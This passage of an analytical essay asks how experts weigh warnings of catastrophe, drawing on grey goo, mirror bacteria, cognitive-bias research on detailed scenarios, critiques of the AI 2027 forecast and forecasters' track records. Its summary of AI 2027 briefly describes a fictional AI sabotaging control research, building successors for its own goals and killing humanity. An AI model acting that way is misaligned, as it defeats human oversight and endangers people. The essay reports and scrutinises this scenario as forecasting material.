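Smalley also had an interest in protecting nanotechnology research. Drexler accused him of fearing that talk of danwould hurt research funding, and quoted him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology. In his last letter, Smalley described essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." But he also made real chemical arguments in his letters, so his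 interests don't fully explain his opposition.

### Drexler's revision of 2004

In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) describes the alternative as a desktop factory that, like a printer, can't move by itself. Such factories would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of free-living machines, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering needed to build a runaway replicator. Drexler now called grey goo "an obsolete distraction".

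Drexler still thought the laws of physics allowed grey goo, but he had decided that nobody would build it by accident while trying to make something useful. This makes a dangerous replicator less likely, but does little to stop someone from building one on purpose. He thought the main danger was what people would deliberately do with the technology in a world of economic and military rivalry.

He also said that researchers had begun to drop small self-replicating machines from their designs more than a decade earlier. Specialists were therefore moving away from the idea well before Joy's 2000 essay and the Houston essays, while the 1986 book continued to frighten people with it. Drexler regretted the scenario's name and thought fewer people would have noticed it if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". This is a problem for the argument view, because a different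 name would not have made the argument any weaker.

### The case against mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, which have the same parts but, like a pair of gloves, can't replace each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions of all these molecules. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it would have to flip thousands of molecules at once.

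In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try. A technical report of 299 pages accompanied the article. Their argument has six steps:

1. Someone could eventually build it. Chemists can already make long mirror strands of DNA and large mirror proteins, while biologists are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Once they can do that, the same method should work with mirror parts.
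2. It could feed itself. Some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those alone. Engineers could also enable it to digest ordinary glucose.
3. Immune systems might not notice it. They detect invaders with receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness. They also struggle to cut mirror proteins into the fragments that help to trigger antibodies.
4. Everyday leaks could then become infections. Bacteria constantly slip through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. It might not clear these.
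5. Little in nature would hold it back. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators and natural antibiotics might fail too.
6. Nobody could call it back. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, and resistant crops some fields, but people could not deploy either across whole ecosystems. A laboratory could make the bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or another laboratory could remove that safeguard.

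The steps are not equally certain. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the authors, told Harvard Magazine in *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was 100% sure that the bacterium would resist ordinary viruses. The authors' article gives no probability for the worst case, widespread lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. It says only that "we cannot rule out" this. Its conclusion doesn't depend on a high probability, because the authors think that mirror bacteria offer little benefit. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without the bacteria.

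### How the biologists came to worry

By 2024, the basic warning about mirror life was over thirty years old. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop, Smith (2025) quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life, and that scientists should consider this in detail before starting. *Wired* printed a similar warning in 2010. Neither stopped scientists from pursuing the idea. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the book *Regenesis*, by George Church and Ed Regis, even presented mirror organisms' lack of interaction with ordinary life as a safety feature. Church later signed the 2024 warning, which treats the same property as the source of the danger.

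In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation. One of them, John Glass, told Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, how the group reacted to the idea of making mirror cells: "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool." The foundation then awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, some of which went to Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, a university announcement by Dillon, lists assessing "the risks and rewards of mirror life" among the researchers' aims. But Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was at the Virginia meeting.

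Ornes describes how the concern spread. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Holden Karnofsky worked, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT in 2019 to study biological dangers, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, about his worries, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't reassure him, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, hoping they would find a flaw, but none of them could. "Something about it was new to every person," Relman said. A larger group that included Szostak and Adamala then spent months trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would pose an existential threat.

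Relman took the lack of a rebuttal as evidence of danger, as Karnofsky had after *Superintelligence*. Relman's evidence was better because he asked the right specialists directly and they tried to answer.

Some people who changed their minds had a lot to lose. Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, realised that twenty years of his own work might be "setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe". Adamala had been developing the technology and is embarrassed that she wasn't the first to raise the risks. In *Don't Make Mirror Life*, an interview with her on The Cognitive Revolution, the host says she began to reconsider particularly after seeing experimental data in which mirror molecules evaded immune systems. That was a demonstration of a sort, but only of molecules, and nobody had seen a mirror cell infect anything.

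These specialists moved much further than the participants in the AI studies, most of whom had heard the main arguments before. The case against mirror life combined several fields, and each expert knew only part of it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, wasn't worried at first because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the steps by which the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies. He could check those steps against what he already knew.

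### What the critics answered

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He objects to broad limits on early research that could produce medicines. He particularly wants to develop mirror ribosomes, which could make mirror proteins efficiently. Adamala would set the limit at mirror ribosomes, because she thinks the path from there to a mirror cell is fairly straightforward.

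Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts both the predicted date for mirror life and the danger it would pose. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary bacteria. He told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

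Other critics point to signs that the immune system can detect reversed molecules. Both left- and right-handed sugars occur in nature, including in germs, and the body recognises both. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* gives the example of anthrax, whose outer capsule contains right-handed amino acids. A vaccine based on that material led to antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. But the paper also says that the body probably couldn't mount the stronger response that needs help from T cells, and that relying on the remaining immune response would not be ideal. *Microbial Primer* adds that some of the body's chemical defences don't depend on handedness and might still work, though it is unclear what would trigger them.

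These objections weaken the third step without refuting it. They also suggest experiments that don't require making anything alive, such as exposing immune cells to mirror proteins and sugars. But the most informative experiment would require the organism that researchers fear, so they can't safely test the whole argument.

### What scientific bodies have concluded

Scientific bodies agree more about what to do than about how large the danger is. By the spring of 2026, UNESCO had recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March, according to BBC Science Focus, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing". In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the American government to start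 early on legislation and treaties because both take so long.

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) is more guarded. It records an American workshop held in September 2025 and is not a consensus report. Its summary of speakers' points includes the view that evidence for assessing the threat is lacking and that opinions vary. Ellington suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, so he evidently took the path to a living cell seriously even though he ranked the danger so low.

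These verdicts are not fully independent. Some of the *Science* article's authors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the National Academies workshop, and Matthew Nicotra co-wrote both the *Science* article and the RAND report.

### How the three cases differ

| | Nuclear chain reaction | Self-replicating assemblers | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early printed warning | 1914, in a novel | 1986 | 1992 |
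| How experts could check it | An experiment that took an afternoon, once they knew of fission | Disputed calculations | Tests on mirror molecules, but not on the organism |
| Whom it alarmed in advance | Szilard, who had thought of the mechanism | Joy, but not Smalley | Dozens of biologists, most of them initially sceptical |
| When they expected the danger | Within a few years, by 1939 | No agreed date | In 10 to 30 years |

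The expected date explains little. In 1939 Fermi's colleagues thought a world war was close and still published, whereas the biologists gave up a goal that was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars to make a mirror microbe. (Part of the first step has since come closer. Quanta Magazine reported in July 2026 that a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness in Adamala's laboratory can divide.)

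Experts changed their views most readily when they could check the argument piece by piece against facts they trusted. Hand could do this with immune receptors, and Fermi with neutrons. Smalley could not do it with Drexler's list of reactions and stayed unconvinced. Experts also had to examine the argument in the first place. The 1992 letter contained the central point about mirror life, but biologists did not examine it seriously for a quarter of a century. Relman says it was "almost a solely theoretical argument 20 years ago". Progress on the parts of mirror life made the argument worth their time, so the demonstration view may explain when experts examine a warning even where it doesn't explain what they conclude.

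The *Science* article can't have persuaded its 38 authors, who changed their minds in meetings and telephone calls before they wrote it. People who heard the same case and rejected it had no reason to sign. The list of names therefore shows that the argument can persuade specialists, including some who had hoped to build mirror bacteria, but it doesn't show how often. Measuring the effect of the article itself would have required asking biologists outside the group to estimate the risk before December 2024 and again afterwards.

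## Whether a detailed scenario raises estimates too far

The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria laid out their case in steps, so that immunologists and ecologists could check the steps they knew about. A scenario also proceeds in steps, but its author adds dates, characters and a plot. On the argument view, this detail makes a forecast easier to check, because a reader in 2026 can see whether the events predicted for 2026 have happened. On the story-and-interest view, it makes a forecast more convincing but less likely to come true.

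Extra detail makes a story less likely. If a story has eight independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all eight happen is about 17% (0.8⁸). A reader who finds each step likely may still think the whole story is likely.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported a test of this on professionals. They had recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

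The invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone. Yet the forecasters' average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the break alone. These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high guesses. The forecasters also put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than to judge the chance of both, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for both.

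No forecaster rated both versions, so none contradicted themselves, and it is hard to say which group was further from the truth. The second group may have guessed too high because the story was plausible. But the first group may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland, in which case the story gave the second group a real reason to worry. The oil result fits this second explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller there because people already think of a price rise when they consider falling consumption. If so, a scenario should most affect experts who have never pictured how a catastrophe could happen, and have little effect on those who have heard similar stories for years.

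The wording of the question matters too. In another test, Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. When other students estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, only about a quarter made the mistake. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the long dispute that followed, in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that asking about frequencies makes many such errors disappear. Forecasters can't count how often a one-off event happens, but they can imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many include it.

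### Imagining, absorption and lists of causes

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. John Carroll showed this in a 1978 paper on the 1976 American presidential election. Before the vote, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that readers who felt more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to it, whether the researchers had labelled it fact or fiction. This suggests that a note saying "this is only one possible future" may not keep a detailed scenario from swaying readers. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it, so people already inclined to agree with the story may have become more absorbed in it.

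In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself, so naming the ways it could happen raises the total probability they assign to it. Students estimated that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When a second group gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the figures added up to 73%.

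The effects of added detail and of listing causes have the best support, because researchers have reproduced both many times, in professionals as well as students. In a 1995 study, doctors considering a patient with abdominal pain gave a 50% chance to everything other than two named diagnoses. When the researchers named three more possibilities, the doctors' estimates for those three and for everything else added up to 69%. But naming far-fetched causes can lower the total. Carroll, Green and Brock studied students, so their results are weaker evidence about experts.

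### How *AI 2027* became a story

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. By early 2027 these systems can do almost all of OpenBrain's programming. China steals one of them, which narrows the American lead. Over the rest of the year, the systems improve themselves until they are superintelligent. Staff see signs that an AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks a memo about this to *The New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

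In one ending, they keep racing. The AI builds successors that serve its own goals, directs a huge expansion of robot factories and, in 2030, kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down for a few months and switch to a safer design that works.

Daniel Kokotajlo's team prepared for their scenario by running about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players acted as governments, companies and AI systems. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview, Kokotajlo describes a game in which someone had the AI systems design reliable lie detectors. The American and Chinese governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, which made a treaty far more credible. The president also used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the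 team had not been thinking about any of this. Working through the details uncovered a consideration that could reasonably change an expert's estimate of the risk in either direction.

But the story was also hard to revise. Eli Lifland, another author, says in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept the events in 2027 because moving them to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the team's own organisation, AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

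The authors still considered 2027 the most likely single year. That is compatible with a later median, because someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still give most of the probability to the many years after it. Several newspapers missed this distinction. They later compared the authors' old most likely year with their new median, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario to explain the distinction.

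Readers also couldn't tell which details the authors believed firmly. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors gave the AI a specific set of goals that they thought only perhaps 10% or 20% likely. He also puts the chance that an AI with goals opposed to ours would kill everyone at less than 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the ending in which it does. A reader who accepts everything up to the AI's victory could therefore reasonably think human extinction about half as likely as the story makes it seem.

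Lifland points out a problem with the obvious alternative of writing down only the most likely event each month. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a cautious author will always leave it out, but the chance of getting through three years without any such event is only about one in three. A scenario with no strange events is therefore probably too calm, although an author who adds a particular strange event will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

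### Testing the model behind the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues published supporting models alongside the story, and these gave critics something to check. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the one that forecast when AI would become a superhuman programmer. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.)

The model extrapolates the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It starts in 2025 at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In one version, to which the forecasters gave a weight of about 40%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

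months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

The total time never reaches 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the curve goes to infinity within four years of any starting point. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 billionths of a second, it would need about 36 doublings to reach 15-minute tasks. Those doublings would take 44 months, and AI would go from 15-minute tasks to tasks of unlimited length in the following month.

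A curve like this could still be a fair approximation over a short period, and the authors' model switches to another method once AI passes a threshold. They chose the curve on the grounds that someone who can do a month-long task needs few new skills to do a two-month one. titotal thought this argument was underdeveloped and drew six curves that all arguably fit the data. On these curves, superhuman programmers arrive anywhere from within a year to never.

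titotal also found that a graph the team had publicised did not match its model, and that one of its arguments for faster growth actually pointed towards slower growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed, withdrew the argument and paid titotal $500. They still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they replied that the critique would not move their median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it might. By July 2025 his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, which AI Futures Project attributes partly to corrections to the model.

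This is good evidence for the argument view, because a critic found real errors and an expert changed his forecast. But the errors could be found because the code was published, and the code could have been published without a story. Hardly any readers checked it. The site had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, before titotal's critique came out in June. titotal doesn't mind rough models or science fiction, but objects to "stapling" one to the other and presenting the result as rigorous research, and says that people have based life decisions on it. One reader replied that they had never trusted the technical analysis much and had been influenced only because these particular authors believed the forecast. This fits the reception view of how people learn from a text.

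The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, thinks the scenario persuades readers mostly through storytelling. He points out that it includes little about how anyone builds the more advanced systems. Where a technical explanation should come, it switches to politics and reports that the President has seen an early version of the next AI in a briefing. Marcus accepts that the appendix contains a decent argument that superhuman programming might arrive by 2027. His own forecast that AI agents would remain at the demonstration stage for years was wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

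It is harder to tell whether the scenario changed any expert's mind about the danger. Bengio recommended it, but he had already been alarmed for two years, and he praised it for helping people notice important questions rather than for its dates. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, which shows how widely it was read but not what he had believed before. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had also offered prizes for rival scenarios, hoping experts would set out their disagreements in the same detail. About 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo told jasmi.news most of the entries were poor.

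### Fiction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on their plot. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a book in three parts, of which the second is a science-fiction disaster story that they offer only as an example. (The reviewer, Scott Alexander, is the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027*.)

They mainly argue that engineers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it, so nobody knows what goals it will have. They expect a superintelligence to seek the Earth's resources for itself and to remove people who might interfere. They compare building one to launching a spacecraft, because engineers can't fix a serious mistake afterwards. Each chapter opens with a fable or an anecdote.

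Unlike a scenario, a fable adds no steps to the forecast, so it doesn't make the forecast less probable. But readers may accept the fable's comparison without checking whether it holds. Comparing the first superintelligence to a spacecraft is useful if the superintelligence can't be corrected, but misleading if people can learn what they need from weaker systems first.

Jeremy Williams (2026), a layman writing on a blog about sustainable living, finds the book engaging and its explanation of machine learning useful in *Book review*, but is put off by the authors' certainty. He asks why a superintelligence would share the drive to consume everything. More specialised critics also criticise the reasoning. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the authors treat open questions as closed. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* criticises the book for examples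 that don't quite make sense and its authors for being unable to update their views. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, criticise the book for lacking evidence.

Some readers did say that their views had changed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as its authors and that "the least I can do is update". But he was crediting them for earlier foresight, which has little to do with fables or a fictional takeover. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025), the institute where both authors work, had reported that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. MIRI did not name them, and it was asking for donations at the time. It also acknowledged that it did not yet know whether the politicians would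 act.

### One path and the sum of many

Marcus put the odds of the *AI 2027* scenario at about one in 26 billion. He assumed eight critical steps, gave each a 5% chance, which he called generous, and multiplied the chances together.

He treated the steps as independent for simplicity, but several of them depend on how fast AI improves, which can change the result a lot. In the earlier example of eight steps at 80%, suppose there is a 75% chance that AI improves quickly, which gives each step a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it improves slowly, which gives each a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all eight happen is now about 50% instead of 17%.

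More importantly, Marcus calculated the chance of one exact story. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that "the probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small", but he expects events to resemble it broadly. If China never steals the AI, for instance, OpenBrain may still race against its American competitors. Suppose the exact story has a one in a thousand chance and is one of 200 equally likely routes to the same ending, only one of which can happen. That ending then has a 20% chance. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be fairly sure of losing without being able to predict the moves.

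This defence is sound, but the story alone can't give a reader reason to believe that most routes lead to the same outcome. That reason has to come from an argument about whether people can control a superintelligence. Without that argument, the reader could just as easily imagine 200 routes on which things turn out fine.

Tversky and Kahneman identified another way scenarios mislead. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many ways, each unlikely. Even when success and failure are equally probable, success makes a better story. An AI takeover is a successful plan, so a reader of *AI 2027* may overlook the many small things that could go wrong for the AI. Keeping an AI under control is also a plan, so an engineer who pictures her company following its safety procedures step by step may equally overlook the ways they could fail.

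Kokotajlo would counter false certainty by writing more branches. If support theory is right, this could make matters worse, because each additional route to disaster may raise readers' estimate of the total risk. To offset this, they would need to see equally detailed routes to ordinary or good outcomes. *AI 2027* has one hopeful ending, and Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a version in which people had much longer to solve the control problem but couldn't make the politics realistic. That may mean such futures are unlikely, or only that they are hard for the team to imagine.

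### The same forecast with and without the story

A randomised trial could compare a vivid story with plain prose by giving one group of experts *AI 2027* and another group only its dated predictions and the reasoning behind them. A third group should read the story together with equally vivid accounts of futures in which AI progress stalls or people keep control.

The story could raise estimates of catastrophic risk without raising them too far, since experts who had never pictured a takeover might have started too low. The researchers should also ask for forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as how well AI will do on particular tests or whether a company will report the theft of a model. If readers of the story made worse forecasts than readers of the plain version, the detail probably misled them, and if they made better ones, it probably helped them think of things they had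 missed. Good short-range forecasts would make it harder to dismiss their higher estimates of catastrophic risk as the effect of vivid storytelling, though they wouldn't prove those estimates right.

The researchers should also let people stop reading whenever they like. Lifland thinks a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. If so, a story could have a large effect on a profession because more people finish it, even if it persuades each reader no more than an abstract argument would.

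## Whether an accurate record earns a forecaster belief

An expert who can't judge the reasoning in *AI 2027* can still consider how well its authors have predicted AI before. Someone who has been right about AI for five years seems worth listening to when he says it may kill everyone. Whether experts do believe forecasters with good records is a separate question from whether they should, and the second is hard to answer when the forecast is of a catastrophe.

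### How to score a probability

Forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Their scores are:

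superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25, so both groups did badly here. But one bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because even when a perfect forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen. A useful record averages scores over many questions. Superforecasters earned their name through such records, and according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) they are about 1.5% of a group of volunteer forecasters. The questions they answered were much more clearly defined than those behind most real decisions.

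The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%. A forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, where lower is better, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.0100. A forecaster could ignore such risks for a whole career with little effect on her average score.

### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled by 2025. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and assuming that the current trend will continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions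 asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and it did at least as well as assuming no change.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results that language models achieved on three standard tests.

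| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

The ratios multiply to about 17, so if the three results were independent, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by about 17 to 1. Adding the Olympiad would raise the odds to about 65 to 1.

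That is too strong, because all these results depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who underestimated that would have missed them all for the same reason. In the extreme case that one cause decided all three test results, the second and third would add nothing to the first, and the combined ratio would be between 2 and 3.5. The right figure lies between that and 17, but 38 questions are too few to determine where.

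The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they generally expected fast progress in their own fields. That optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate technology. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

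The institute then compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Knowing who forecast best therefore can't settle the dispute about extinction. The test was weak for AI, however, because many of the 38 questions concerned other subjects, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging whether people can control a superintelligence.

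More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) made a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most since early 2025. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that when company heads promised something within six months, a reader who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

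This fits poorly with the story-and-interest view. Executives have the strongest commercial reason to exaggerate what AI will soon do, yet a listener who dismissed their forecasts for that reason would have made worse forecasts herself. Todd's comparison doesn't score claims about danger, so it doesn't show that she should believe what executives say about it.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He also graded his own forecasts on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. He had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

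Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and different groups had often answered different questions, so his ranking is less reliable than a tournament's. Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that the AI Digest ran for people who follow AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that its respondents expected AI to score 88% on a programming test by the end of 2025, but the best system scored 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

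### Grading a story

A scenario is harder to score because its author rarely attaches a probability to each event. Somebody has to decide which sentences count as predictions and whether they came true.

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on an August 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which told a story for each year up to 2026. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025), Jonny Spicer picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and spent about an hour grading them, mostly by intuition.

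| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

This grading is external but not wholly independent, because Spicer changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others. Some verdicts are also debatable. For example, Spicer marked down the prediction that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024, but a reader replied that the prediction had seemed completely right.

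Still, Kokotajlo's correct predictions would have been hard to make by luck. He expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer, in teams, before they answered, which fairly describes the reasoning models and agents that followed. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had asked what the obvious next step would be after each technology, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He wrongly expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024. He also thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

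Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the first part of *AI 2027* themselves, and estimated that real progress was moving first at 65% and later at 75% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, a rise in a test score that takes six months in the scenario takes eight months in reality. An event the scenario places two years after its start would come after two years and eight months.

The headline figure depends on how it is calculated. In February 2026, the forecasters got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the first method, which gave the lower figures. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but 66% of the pace in the faulty graph they had originally published. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that by August they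 put the range at 70% to 90%, after dropping the oldest predictions. Those included a clear miss, a forecast that AI would score 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

They also acknowledged that the scenario got some events wrong. It has China concentrating its AI efforts under state direction in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. The public was also slower than they expected to regard AI as an important issue, at least in the survey they had chosen as a measure.

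Other graders of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, disagree about its worst error. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong, the forecast that open models would fade. *How did Leopold do* considers the revenue forecast the worst error, because Aschenbrenner expected annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure its writer could find was $60 billion. But by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July, so whether the forecast failed depends on whether one company has to earn the whole sum.

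### Ray Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

Ray Kurzweil has the most disputed record of any forecaster in this field. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which helped to alarm Bill Joy, has a chapter of predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of these predictions and judged 115 entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. Counting both groups, he put his accuracy at 86%.

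Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade the predictions in the same book. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine of them rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, taken from Wikipedia, and found an accuracy of 7%.

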